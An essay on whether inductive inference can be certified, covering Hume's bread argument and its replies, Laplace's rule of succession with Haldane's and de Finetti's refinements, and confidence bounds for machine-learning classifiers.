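# Can Inductive Inference Be Made Reliable Enough to Trust?

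## What inductive inference is and what certifying a learned belief would mean

Inductive inference is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved cases or to a general claim. People reason this way when they expect the next loaf of bread to nourish them because earlier loaves did, and so do physicians when they expect a drug to help a new patient because it helped earlier ones. Aristotle distinguished reasoning "from particulars to universals" from the syllogism, and Francis Bacon promoted induction as the way to gain knowledge in his *New Organon* of 1620. Scientific laws, most everyday beliefs about the future, and the predictions of machine learning systems all depend on it.

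David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify inductive inference without arguing in a circle. In the twentieth, Karl Popper stressed that a single counterexample refutes a general claim that no number of favourable cases can prove. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about risk, holds that past data are least reliable as a guide to the rare events that matter most. People still rely on learned beliefs, so the practical question is how far anyone can vouch for such a belief before relying on it.

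### Deduction and induction

From the premises "it rains every day this month" and "today is in this month", it follows that it rains today. This argument is deductively valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Philosophers call a valid argument sound when its premises are true. Concluding that it will rain today only because it has rained every day so far this month is inductive reasoning. The premise can be true and the conclusion false, since a dry day can follow twenty wet ones.

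The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that a deduction draws out information its premises already contain. An inductive inference is ampliative, which means that its conclusion goes beyond its premises. It can yield a forecast or a law of nature only because it is ampliative, so its invalidity is not in itself a fault. Textbooks instead call an inductive argument strong if its premises make the conclusion likely, and cogent if the premises are also true. The same encyclopedia's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* notes that textbooks disagree about how to distinguish the two kinds of argument, and that some do so by what the arguer intends. For judging learned beliefs, it is enough that an inductive inference can have true premises and a false conclusion.

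We can make the inductive argument about the rain valid by adding the premise that if it has rained every day so far this month, it will rain today. But the doubt about the conclusion then becomes doubt about that premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a weaker premise, that an unbroken run of wet days makes rain today probable. We can then deduce that rain is probable today, but the weaker premise still needs support. The natural support is a record of earlier wet spells that lasted another day, and applying that record to the present spell is again inductive reasoning. The same problem arises more generally when a defender of induction appeals to the uniformity of nature, because the sceptic answers that only ampliative reasoning could establish that principle. Adding the premise is still useful because it shows exactly which assumption might be false.

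### Justification, reliability and certification

Discussions of induction often treat three questions as one: whether anyone can justify induction, whether it is reliable, and whether anyone can certify a particular learned belief.

To justify induction would be to give reasons for thinking that its conclusions are true or likely. In 1912, Bertrand Russell distinguished such reasons from the psychological causes of expectation. Repetition causes people and animals to expect more of the same, but this does not by itself give them a reason to expect it. Popper later illustrated the difference with a person whose mental habits do not follow the rules of induction. If the only defence of those rules is that most minds work that way, we can say that this person is unusual but cannot explain why he is irrational.

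A method is reliable if it gives true or accurate conclusions in a stated range of circumstances, whether or not anyone can show that it does. Someone can therefore deny that induction has a justification without predicting that it will fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Hume denied that reason underpins inductive inference and attributed it to custom, yet he thought that custom serves people well and may even be less liable to error than slow deliberate reasoning.

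To certify a belief is to show, before it is used, that it is true or that its error lies below a stated bound. A certificate is conditional when it rests on assumptions that the data do not establish. Russell's example of the stopped clock, which Vandenburgh (2023) uses in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, shows why a reliable method is not enough to certify a single belief. A person looks at a clock that shows 8:14, and it is 8:14, but the clock stopped long ago. Reading clocks is a reliable way to tell the time, but this person's belief is true only by luck.

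Conditional certificates are available even if Hume was right. Sterkenburg (2023) argues in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical framework for analysing machine learning methods, can provide them. The theory's guarantees hold only relative to assumptions the user brings. Sterkenburg holds that inquiry always starts from beliefs that nobody seriously doubts at the time, so the useful question is how to improve on them. This is a fair description of how people learn, but it leaves the starting beliefs without a certificate, and a user who starts from bad ones gets little from the theory.

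### How strong a certificate can be

The strongest certificate would show that a belief is certainly true. Induction cannot supply one for an unobserved case. Someone who waits until the end of the month can certify that it rained every day, but by then no unobserved days are left, so the inference is no longer inductive.

A weaker certificate establishes that a particular belief has a high probability of being true given the evidence, for instance that this patient is ill given this test result. A certificate of low average error is weaker still for the individual case, because it covers many uses taken together without guaranteeing any one of them. Vandenburgh gives a medical example of how little such a certificate can establish. If 2 per cent of patients have a disease, a system that always answers "no disease" is right 98 times in 100, although its answers don't depend on the patients'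 health and it misses everyone who is ill.

Vandenburgh concludes that trust requires knowledge, and that a known belief must not only be reliably formed but also not be one that could easily have been wrong. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, reply that odd inner workings matter only to the extent that they lower accuracy in practice. The disease example doesn't settle this dispute, because a hospital that counts missed cases separately from false alarms will catch the useless system at once. The example therefore counts against plain accuracy as a measure, but not against other averages. The stopped clock is harder to dismiss in this way, because no count of past successes can rule out that the present one is luck.

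A method can also be certified by showing that it succeeds in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) gives the example of an ornithologist who wants to know whether all ravens are black. She answers "yes" after the first black raven and keeps that answer unless she sees a raven of another colour, when she changes it permanently to "no". She is sure to settle on the correct answer about the ravens she observes, either at the start or when she sees one that isn't black. A colleague who never generalises will never answer "yes", even if it is true. But the ornithologist may never learn that she has settled on the correct answer, since, in William James's phrase, "no bell tolls". She can be certain about her method and still uncertain about today's answer. The guarantee also doesn't limit how long a wrong answer may last, which is a serious gap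 for someone who must act this week.

### Machines that learn from examples

*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) describes machine learning as the inference of general rules from examples. For instance, an engineer gives a program several thousand emails labelled "spam" or "not spam", and the program searches a set of candidate rules, its hypothesis class, for one that fits the labels. The goal is to sort emails that nobody has labelled yet. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls machine learning "in essence, automated induction".

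*Practical machine learning is learning on small samples* (2025) argues instead that finding a rule that fits the training examples is not induction, because the rule so far describes only those examples. The inductive step comes when somebody extends the rule to the general population. The distinction is logically correct but changes little in practice, since almost everyone who trains a spam filter intends to use it on new mail. It does help show that people are responsible for the inductive step. Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, point out that a filter's score on held-out examples carries over to later use only if later cases resemble the earlier ones, and that people make this inductive assumption about the system. Hume asked what justifies expecting bread to nourish us because it has done so before, and the same question therefore applies to expecting the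 filter to keep working.

### Three tools, with numbers

Most certificates for learned rules assume that cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each case comes separately from the same unchanging source. Suppose that 30 per cent of all messages are spam. If messages are i.i.d., the chance that two in a row are both spam is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But if spam arrives in bursts, so that the message after a spam message has an 80 per cent chance of being spam, the chance of two in a row rises to 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, even if the overall share of spam stays at 30 per cent. The messages are then no longer independent, and a thousand messages from a few bursts contain much less evidence than a thousand separate draws. If the share of spam climbs to 50 per cent next month, the source has changed, and the messages are no longer identically distributed.

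Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on how people collected the data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider it safe for handwritten digits from many different writers, but badly wrong for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists know the properties of only a few hand-picked compounds. A rule that fits those compounds may do poorly on the rest.

A prior probability is the probability someone assigns to a hypothesis before considering the data. Take again a disease that affects 2 per cent of patients, and suppose that a test detects 90 per cent of the ill and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy. Of 1,000 patients, 18 of the 20 who are ill test positive, and so do 49 of the 980 who are healthy. A positive result therefore means illness in 18 of 67 cases, or about 27 per cent. In a specialist clinic where 20 per cent of patients have the disease,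 the same test gives 180 true positives and 40 false ones per 1,000 patients, so a positive result means illness in about 82 per cent of cases. The difference comes entirely from the prior. Doctors can often estimate the prior from counts of earlier patients, though doing so is itself an inductive step. No such counts exist for a hypothesis such as "the course of nature will stay the same". *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) accepts probability as a flawless calculus but denies that it answers Hume.

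A confidence bound limits the chance that a sample gives a misleading estimate, and it doesn't require a prior. Suppose an engineer has settled on a spam filter and then tests it on 1,000 fresh messages, of which it sorts 950 correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the cases are i.i.d., the chance that the success rate on n cases differs from the true accuracy by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For 1,000 messages and a margin of five percentage points (t = 0.05), this is about 0.013. The engineer can report an accuracy between 90 and 100 per cent, using a procedure that gives a wrong range at most about 1.3 per cent of the time. With only 100 messages, the formula gives about 1.2, which guarantees nothing at that margin because no probability exceeds 1.

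Grote, Genin and Sullivan emphasise in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a guarantee like the figure of 13 in 1,000 holds only before the sampling. Once the engineer has the 1,000 messages, they are either representative or not, and the bound does not give the probability that this particular filter is bad. Calculating that probability would again require a prior. The bound also requires that the engineer did not choose the filter by its performance on the same messages, because the rule that happens to do best on a sample tends to look better there than it is. Machine learning practitioners therefore set aside a test set, which they use once.

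Statistical learning theory can also cover a rule that the engineer chooses by its fit to the sample, provided that the hypothesis class is not too rich. Sterkenburg states the central guarantee, called "probably approximately correct" learning, in terms of two small numbers, δ and ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a large enough i.i.d. sample, the method selects a rule whose expected error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most ε. If the best rule in the class gets 30 per cent of cases wrong, a method that meets the guarantee with ε = 0.02 may still select a rule that gets 32 per cent wrong.

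All of these figures depend on the source of the data. Vandenburgh, following work by DeGrave and colleagues, describes a hospital that trains a system to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The images of infected patients come from one public collection and those of uninfected patients from another. The system does extremely well in testing, partly because the two collections differ in features such as the space above the patient's shoulders. A confidence bound on that test result could be mathematically correct but would apply only to the two collections, and the hospital needs a bound for its own patients. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) observes that as people apply machine learning to more general problems, the assumptions they need become more complex and harder to defend in advance.

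A complete certificate for a learned belief must state what it guarantees, on what assumption, and how it can fail. The engineer with the spam filter guarantees at least 90 per cent accuracy, assuming that future messages come independently from the same source as the 1,000 test messages. The guarantee fails if the test messages happened to be unrepresentative or if spammers change their habits. A certificate for Hume's bread, a claim about all swans, an aircraft's software or a language model's answers would need the same three parts, and for some of these even the guarantee is hard to state.

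## Hume's bread: whether induction can be justified without circularity

David Hume set out his argument about induction twice, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and, more briefly, in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). His example in the *Enquiry* is the expectation that bread will continue to nourish us. He asked what reasoning, if any, leads from our past experience of bread to that expectation, without suggesting that we abandon it.

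According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers hardly ever connected Hume's name with a "problem of induction" before the early twentieth century. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad called the missing justification for induction a "skeleton in the cupboard" of inductive logic, and the problem has since been associated with Hume.

### How the argument runs

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume points out that we can perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but neither our senses nor our reason can tell us what makes it fit to support a human body. He imagines Adam, newly created with perfect powers of reason, looking at water for the first time. Adam could not have inferred from its fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him. People know the effects of water and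 bread only from experience.

But people learn directly from experience only about the loaves they have eaten, at the times when they ate them. The forecast "Bread like this will nourish me" neither restates the past report "Bread like this has always nourished me" nor obviously follows from it. If people reason from the report to the forecast, they must use an intermediate step, and Hume asks anyone who thinks they reason this way to produce it.

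In *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume holds that if reason produced inductive inference, it would have to rely on the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the relevant respect. He then looks for an argument that could establish this principle, and he recognises only two kinds.

A demonstrative argument proves a claim that nobody can coherently conceive to be false, such as that three times five is half of thirty. But we can easily conceive of nature changing its course. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow except that it tastes of salt or feels like fire. A loaf that looks like every earlier loaf but fails to nourish is just as conceivable, so no demonstrative argument can rule it out.

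The other kind is a probable argument, which for Hume means an argument from experience. The natural one is that nature has been uniform so far, with bread, fire and snow behaving each day as they did the day before, so it will presumably be uniform tomorrow. But this repeats the inference about the bread on a larger scale. Experience covers only the past, and anyone who extends it to tomorrow already relies on the uniformity principle. Hume concludes that whoever tries to prove the principle this way "must be evidently going in a circle".

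The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs the argument from eight premises. Applied to the bread, they come to this:

1. Every argument is either demonstrative or probable.
2. The inference from past loaves to the next one presupposes the uniformity principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only conclusions whose denial is a contradiction.
4. Denying the uniformity principle is not a contradiction.
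5. Any probable argument for the uniformity principle presupposes that same principle.
6. An argument for a principle may not presuppose the principle.
7. If there is no argument for the uniformity principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one.
8. If no chain of reasoning leads there, the inference is not justified.

Premises 3 and 4 rule out a demonstrative argument for uniformity, and premises 5 and 6 rule out a probable one. By premise 1, there is no other kind. Premises 2 and 7 then imply that no reasoning supports the inference about bread, and by premise 8, the inference is therefore unjustified.

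The Stanford Encyclopedia takes a demonstrative argument to be one that makes no appeal to observation. This makes premise 1 hard to deny, since an argument either appeals to something that somebody has observed or it does not. If "demonstrative" meant "deductive", premise 3 would be false, because "It will rain today" is not a necessary truth, yet people can deduce it from premises about this month's weather. Hume's argument also works without any general uniformity principle. The next loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction, and any empirical argument that it will nourish must itself infer an unobserved case from observed ones.

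Hume considers at length the reply that the loaves we have eaten reveal a hidden power in bread that guarantees nourishment. He answers that those loaves show at most that they had the power when somebody ate them. Supposing that a similar-looking loaf has it too repeats the original inference, and citing further experience to defend that inference raises the same question again, without end. Hume adds that hidden natures do sometimes change while appearances stay the same. For example, flour from rye infected with ergot, a poisonous fungus, can make a loaf that harms the people who eat it, though it may look much like any other.

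Some philosophers have nonetheless looked for an argument that does not draw on observation. Immanuel Kant held that we can know some truths about the world without observation, because concepts such as causation are preconditions of having experience at all. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argue instead that a long run of nourishing loaves would be a strange coincidence unless some law of nature lay behind it, and that it is rational to accept the best explanation. Critics ask why the best explanation could not be a law that holds only for the period observed so far. Foster replies that such a law would be more mysterious than one without a time limit. This is plausible, but someone who wonders whether nature will change has no reason yet to think that the less mysterious law is the true one. Others aim only to show that the next loaf will probably nourish, and their calculations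 require a prior probability and a model of how the cases arise.

### Custom, and what Hume concluded from it

In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, the fifth section of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that "custom or habit", rather than argument, leads people to expect the next loaf to be like past ones. He means a tendency that repetition produces without any reasoning. Someone who has often found heat together with flame cannot see a flame without expecting heat. Hume compares this to feeling love for a person who has been kind to us, which no reasoning can produce or prevent.

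Hume argues that our expectations from experience come from custom rather than reason. By reasoning, we can draw the same conclusions from one circle as from all the circles in the universe. But when we learn from experience, we draw a conclusion from a thousand instances that we would not draw from one, even if the instances are exactly alike. Custom can explain the difference, because repetition can strengthen a habit even though repeating a premise proves nothing more. Hume also points out that a child who has burnt a finger on a candle avoids candles afterwards. Anyone who credits the child with an argument for the uniformity of nature should be able to say what the argument is, and philosophers have not found it.

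Hume thinks some inductions are better than others, although all of them rest on custom. His *Treatise* gives eight rules for judging causes and effects, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. One is that if two similar objects have different effects, the difference must come from some way in which the objects differ. Hume also allows that one careful experiment can establish a cause. Someone who generalises from it relies on a broader principle, that like objects in like circumstances produce like effects, which "millions" of experiments support. That principle also comes from custom.

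Scholars disagree about what Hume's argument shows. If he meant that induction has no rational standing, it would seem no better than soothsaying, yet he condemned superstition and wanted an experimental science of human nature. Antony Flew and David Stove therefore accused him of inconsistency. Don Garrett defended another reading in a public debate in Edinburgh, published as *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy* (Garrett and Millican 2011). He takes "reason" in Hume to mean simply the faculty of making inferences. Hume's conclusion then belongs to what we would now call cognitive psychology, and says that people do not arrive at inductive beliefs by first inferring that nature is uniform. Whether they ought to hold those beliefs is a further question. Garrett grants that the finding affects this question in one way, since a belief in uniformity cannot owe its credibility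 to an argument independent of induction if there is no such argument.

Loeb (2006), in *Psychology, epistemology, and skepticism in Hume's argument about induction*, objects to both the sceptical and the purely psychological readings. The first conflicts with Hume's endorsements of induction throughout the first book of the *Treatise*, and the second cannot explain why Hume objects that an inductive proof of uniformity begs the question. Loeb thinks Hume took it as given that induction is justified, and therefore concluded that a bad argument could not be its cause. Qu, in *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*, relies on Hume's statement in the *Enquiry* that if argument does not lead the mind to take the inductive step, "some other principle of equal weight and authority" must do so. Qu argues that custom could not equal reason in authority if it only caused beliefs, so Hume must have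 denied induction one kind of justification and granted it another.

The dispute has lasted partly because Hume words his objection to the circle differently in his two versions. In the *Treatise* the objection is about causes: "the same principle cannot be both the cause and effect of another". This fits Garrett's reading. In the *Enquiry* he objects that the arguer takes the point at issue for granted, which is a fault in an argument whether or not anyone finds it persuasive. This fits the readings of Loeb and Qu. Millican (2025), in *Hume, Naturalism and Scepticism*, warns against treating Hume's appeal to human nature as a general answer to doubt. He argues that Hume's scepticism about induction is real and that the naturalness of our beliefs does not resolve it. None of these readings supplies a non-circular argument that the next loaf will nourish, although on Qu's reading the eater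 is entitled to expect that it will, even without a proof to offer anyone else.

Some later philosophers accepted the gap. Popper denied that science needs induction, while Hans Reichenbach and Gerhard Schurz gave up on showing that induction will succeed and asked whether it does at least as well as any rival method. Four other replies try to justify induction itself or to show that it does not need the kind of justification Hume sought.

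### Induction in support of itself

One reply accepts the circularity but denies that it is vicious. Take the rule that if most observed cases of some kind have a certain property, we should infer that most cases of that kind have it. Inferences that follow this rule have mostly succeeded so far, so by the same rule we may infer that most inferences of this kind succeed. This argument relies on the rule to reach its conclusion, but none of its premises states that the rule is reliable. Philosophers call such an argument rule-circular, whereas a premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. James Van Cleve and David Papineau have argued that only premise-circularity is vicious.

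In defence of this view, philosophers often point out that deduction is in the same position. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, Achilles tries to make a Tortoise accept a simple deduction. The Tortoise accepts p and that p implies q, but will not accept q. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, and adding more premises of the same sort does not help. Someone who refuses to use a rule cannot acquire it by agreeing to statements about it. If we do not reject deduction because of the Tortoise, perhaps we should not demand a defence of induction that no basic form of reasoning can have.

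Bad rules can pass the same test. In Gideon Rosen's Princeton course notes, a Counterinductivist holds that any regularity in her experience so far will fail in the next case. She has seen only cold snow, so she expects the next snow to be warm. Suppose she also expects each loaf of bread to poison her because all the earlier ones nourished her. She has been wrong every time, but by her rule, that record of failure is evidence that her next forecast will be right. Wesley Salmon raised this objection in the 1960s. Rosen also describes a Cautious Martian, who draws no conclusions about the unobserved. The Martian agrees that induction has worked until now but asks why that is a reason to expect it to work in the future.

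Papineau concedes that the argument will persuade neither of them and replies that it was "not supposed to do very much". On this view, it lets people who already reason inductively check their own beliefs. The check has some content because induction could have failed it. If most inductive forecasts had turned out wrong, anyone who applied induction to that record would have had to conclude that induction is unreliable. Under the same check, a Counterinductivist whose forecasts had come true would have to expect her next ones to fail, so she can endorse her rule only while it fails. This makes her rule unattractive, but it does not prove that the rule will fail tomorrow.

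A rule-circular argument is therefore of some use to a person who wants assurance of reliability, provided he already trusts induction. He can check whether a forecasting method's record counts against it by its own standards, which is worth doing because many methods would fail. But he cannot use the result to persuade someone who does not already rely on induction to trust it, and he learns nothing about the chance that the next loaf of bread will fail to nourish him.

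### Strawson on what "reasonable" means

Peter Strawson thought that the demand for a justification rested on a confusion. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952) he argued that to call a belief about the unobserved reasonable is to say that the evidence supports it, which means that it meets inductive standards. We can ask whether a particular regulation is legal by checking it against the law, but it makes no sense to ask whether the law as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to check it against. Similarly, a forecast about bread may be unreasonable because it rests on a single loaf, but there is no standard by which induction in general could be unreasonable. Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a related point. If somebody denies that information about the past could ever be grounds for a belief about the future, we may ask what they would accept as grounds.

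This is a good answer to anyone who calls induction irrational merely because it isn't deduction. Salmon and other critics reply that it leaves Hume's question unanswered. The Counterinductivist might speak a language in which "reasonable" means "supported by counter-induction". She and we would then each be reasonable in our own sense of the word, but we couldn't work out from these definitions whose forecasts about bread will come true. Strawson himself thought that induction is rational by definition, but that its continued success depends on how the world is.

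By 1985 Strawson had moved closer to Hume. He held that sceptical doubts are idle because nature commits us to forming beliefs inductively, and that we use reason within this commitment to correct particular beliefs and methods. Crispin Wright has developed the idea that we are entitled to some basic principles, including the uniformity of nature, without having to argue for them. Salmon objected to earlier proposals of this kind that resting scientific method on postulates nobody can justify makes it "a matter of faith", and his objection applies here too.

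If Strawson is right, someone can certify that a belief was formed properly, just as a hospital inquiry can find that a doctor followed accepted practice even though the patient died. Such a finding matters for assigning blame, but it does not show that the treatment was likely to work. Similarly, a person about to eat bread would want to know whether it is likely to nourish them, and also whether their belief that it will was formed properly.

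### Reliability that nobody can prove

Externalists reject the eighth premise of the reconstruction, that a belief needs a chain of reasoning behind it to be justified. They hold that facts the believer cannot check may be enough. On Van Cleve's version, someone who has justified beliefs about past loaves and infers that the next one will nourish has a justified belief as long as inferences of this kind are reliable. She does not first have to show that they are. This fits the case of the child and the candle, since the child seems to know that the flame will burn but has not refuted Hume's argument.

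Externalism also helps the defender of rule-circular arguments. According to externalists, only a reliable rule can produce a justified conclusion. If induction is reliable, a person who applies it to its own record ends up with a justified belief that it is reliable. The Counterinductivist's argument has the same form, but it doesn't justify her conclusion if her rule is unreliable.

All of this depends on whether induction is reliable, which is what the sceptic wanted to know. The Counterinductivist can equally say that her beliefs are justified if her rule is reliable. Someone who does not already trust either rule cannot tell from these two conditional claims which person is justified. Externalists accept this. They hold that a person can have a justified belief without being able to show that it is justified. Much ordinary knowledge supports this view, since people knew things by sight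 long before anyone understood how eyes work.

But a certificate also requires showing that the method is reliable, so externalism cannot provide one. At best, someone who wants a certificate can learn from externalism to investigate whether the method is reliable in the circumstances where they will use it. Those circumstances have to be stated, because judging rye bread by its looks may be reliable where millers clean their grain and unreliable after a wet summer in a village that eats whatever it harvests. Such investigations are themselves inductive, so they can reduce the doubt but not remove it.

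### Norton's local facts

Since 2003, John Norton has denied that inductive inferences share a single presupposition. Critics had long complained that the uniformity principle is too vague to support induction. The future resembles the past in some respects but not others, and the principle does not specify which. A woman of 39 has been under 40 on every birthday so far, but this gives her no reason to expect to be under 40 on the next one. Hume himself observed that nobody expects all eggs to taste the same, even though they look so alike.

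On Norton's material theory, facts about the subject matter separate good inductions from bad ones. In his example, chemists who find that some samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius may conclude that all samples do, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. If some samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, we may not conclude that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two arguments have the same form, so form cannot explain why only the first is good. For bread, the relevant facts are what flour contains and how the human gut breaks it down. These facts also explain why bread suits a person and not a lion, which Hume thought nobody could ultimately explain.

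Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha find a logical error in Hume's argument here. Every inductive inference may presuppose something without all of them presupposing the same thing, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. If different inferences rest on different facts, using one induction to defend another need not be circular.

But she faces a regress. We know how the gut breaks down starch because physiologists studied some people and generalised to others. That generalisation relied on further facts, such as the similarity of human digestive enzymes, which people also learned by induction. Norton thinks the regress ends harmlessly. Okasha says more cautiously that an infinite regress may be less bad than a vicious circle. Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism, and Hume would have agreed, since he used the same sort of regress against the appeal to hidden powers.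 Other critics doubt that Norton can do without general rules. Okasha's example of induction without rules is a person who revises probabilities as evidence comes in, but everyone who does this follows the same rule for revising them. If all inductions share even one rule, an inductive defence of that rule will again be rule-circular.

Norton's theory is therefore incomplete as an answer to Hume, unless he can show where the regress stops and why it may stop there. It is still the most useful of these replies for someone who wants a conditional certificate, because the certificate can rest on a local fact. A miller can check that his flour contains no ergot and can foresee how the certificate would fail, whereas nobody can test the uniformity of nature on its own or know how to repair that assumption. This advantage depends on the local fact being better supported than the conclusion drawn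 from it. A miller who tests each delivery of rye still assumes that the test will work tomorrow as it did today, but he has better grounds for vouching for his flour than one who judges it by colour.

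## Laplace's sunrise: how probable a pattern becomes after many repetitions

Even if nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish, past loaves might make it probable, and mathematicians have tried to calculate how probable. Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman, found the basic method, and his essay on it appeared in 1764, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have written it in reply to Hume's *Enquiry*. Ten years later the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same approach to find the chance that an event will happen again when it has happened every time so far, and his best-known example is the sunrise.

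### The rule of succession

Laplace's method treats each morning like a draw from an urn that holds white and black balls in an unknown proportion, with each ball returned before the next draw. A white ball is a success, here a sunrise. The proportion of white balls, θ, is therefore the chance of success on each draw. Laplace saw no reason to favour any value of θ, so he gave all values between 0 and 1 the same prior probability. This is called a uniform prior.

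We can derive the rule without calculus. We choose a point at random on a line one unit long and call its distance from the left end θ. Each trial is another random point, and it counts as a success if it falls to the left of the original point, which happens with chance θ. After n trials with s successes, the line has n + 1 points, including the original, and they leave n + 2 gaps for the next point. If we know only the order of the points, not their positions, the next point is equally likely to fall into any gap. Since s + 1 of the gaps lie to the left of the original point, the chance of another success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The logician John Venn later called this formula the rule of succession.

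If 90 of 100 balls drawn were white, the rule gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next will be white. Laplace dated the start of history to 5,000 years before his own time, or 1,826,213 days, and the sun had risen on every one. The rule then gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. He immediately added that the number would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what governs the days and seasons.

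People who forget this warning get absurd results. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) applies the rule to human lives, where it gives a ten-year-old an 11/12 chance of living another year and an 80-year-old an 81/82 chance. The rule assumes that we know only the number of successes and failures, and that every trial has the same chance of success. Neither assumption holds here, because we know a great deal about ageing and the chance of dying changes with age.

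### From the next sunrise to every sunrise

The rule gives a high probability to the next success but a much lower one to a long run of them. Under the uniform prior, the chance that n trials all succeed is the average of θⁿ over all values of θ, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance that n + m trials all succeed is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all succeed after n successes:

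(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After 1,000 successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 0.999, but the probability that the next 1,000 all succeed is only about 0.5. Laplace's record of sunrises gives about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for another 5,000 years. The probability that all future trials succeed falls towards zero as their number grows, so the probability that the sun will always rise is zero, however many sunrises people have seen.

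*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces how scholars reacted to Laplace's rule. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, calculated in 1847 that after 100 favourable cases the odds are 1,000 to 101 against another 1,000 cases all being favourable. He accepted the mathematics but thought that people rightly bring other knowledge to such questions, above all the belief that uniform laws govern nature, so he regarded the rule's figures as lower limits. The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected in 1939 that the figure for a long run did not match "my state of belief or anybody else's".

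The zero comes from the prior. A uniform prior spreads probability over infinitely many values of θ and gives none to any single value, including θ = 1, at which every trial succeeds. Bayes's method multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a number that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys argued in 1921 that an exact law should receive some prior probability of its own, and in 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a rule of succession on this basis. Suppose we give the law a prior of 0.01 and spread the other 0.99 evenly over the values of θ. If the law is true, 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials are certain. If it is false, their probability is 1/1,001. The record is thus 1,001 times as probable under the law, which changes the odds on the law from 1 to 99 to 1,001 to 99.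 Its probability is now about 0.91. Other priors give very different answers from the same record:

| Prior probability of the exact law | Law, after 1,000 successes | Next 1,000 all succeed, after 1,000 successes | Law, after Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99995 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999995 |

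If we give the hypothesis that the sun always rises a prior probability of 0.5, the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow drops from Laplace's one in 1.8 million to about one in 3.3 trillion, based on the same number of observed sunrises.

The answer also depends on what we expect if the law is false. If we spread probability evenly over θ, a long unbroken run is very surprising without a law. Someone might instead expect a strong tendency with exceptions in about 1 per cent of cases. A formula in Wagenmakers and colleagues covers priors of this kind. For one of them, 1,000 successes are only 11 times as probable if the law holds exactly as if it is false. They then raise the law's probability from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.91 under the even spread.

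Popper rejected the remedy. He held that every universal law has a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can make it more probable, as *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) reports. The rules of probability require neither zero nor 0.01. *From Hume to Jaynes* concludes that Jeffreys solved "the arithmetic but not the logic", because the data cannot determine how much prior probability the law should get. The table supports that conclusion for records of ordinary length. People who start from different positive priors will come to agree if the record is long enough, but how long it must be depends on how small their priors are.

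### Exchangeability and the source of the prior

Laplace defended his uniform prior by the Principle of Indifference, which requires us to give alternatives equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. Its critics object that we can divide up the alternatives in more than one way. Someone who knows nothing about θ, the chance of success on each trial, also knows nothing about θ², the chance of two successes in a row. The probability that the first trial succeeds is 1/2 if she spreads her probability evenly over θ, but 2/3 if she spreads it evenly over θ².

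The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used neither the principle nor the urn. He treated a probability as one person's degree of belief. A person regards a sequence of trials as exchangeable if the probability she gives to a series of results depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. If she regards her incoming emails as exchangeable, she must consider three spam messages followed by three genuine ones exactly as probable as three of each in alternation. She won't regard them as exchangeable if she knows that spam arrives in bursts.

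De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an infinite sequence as exchangeable makes the same forecasts as someone who believes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success and has a prior over that chance. Under mild conditions, these forecasts also move towards the observed frequency. Wagenmakers and colleagues say that the theorem thereby solves Hume's problem. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that exchangeability is itself a natural way to make Hume's uniformity assumption precise, since it treats past and future cases alike. Someone who suspects that nature will change next year doesn't regard the days before and after the change as exchangeable, and the theorem gives her no reason to start doing so.

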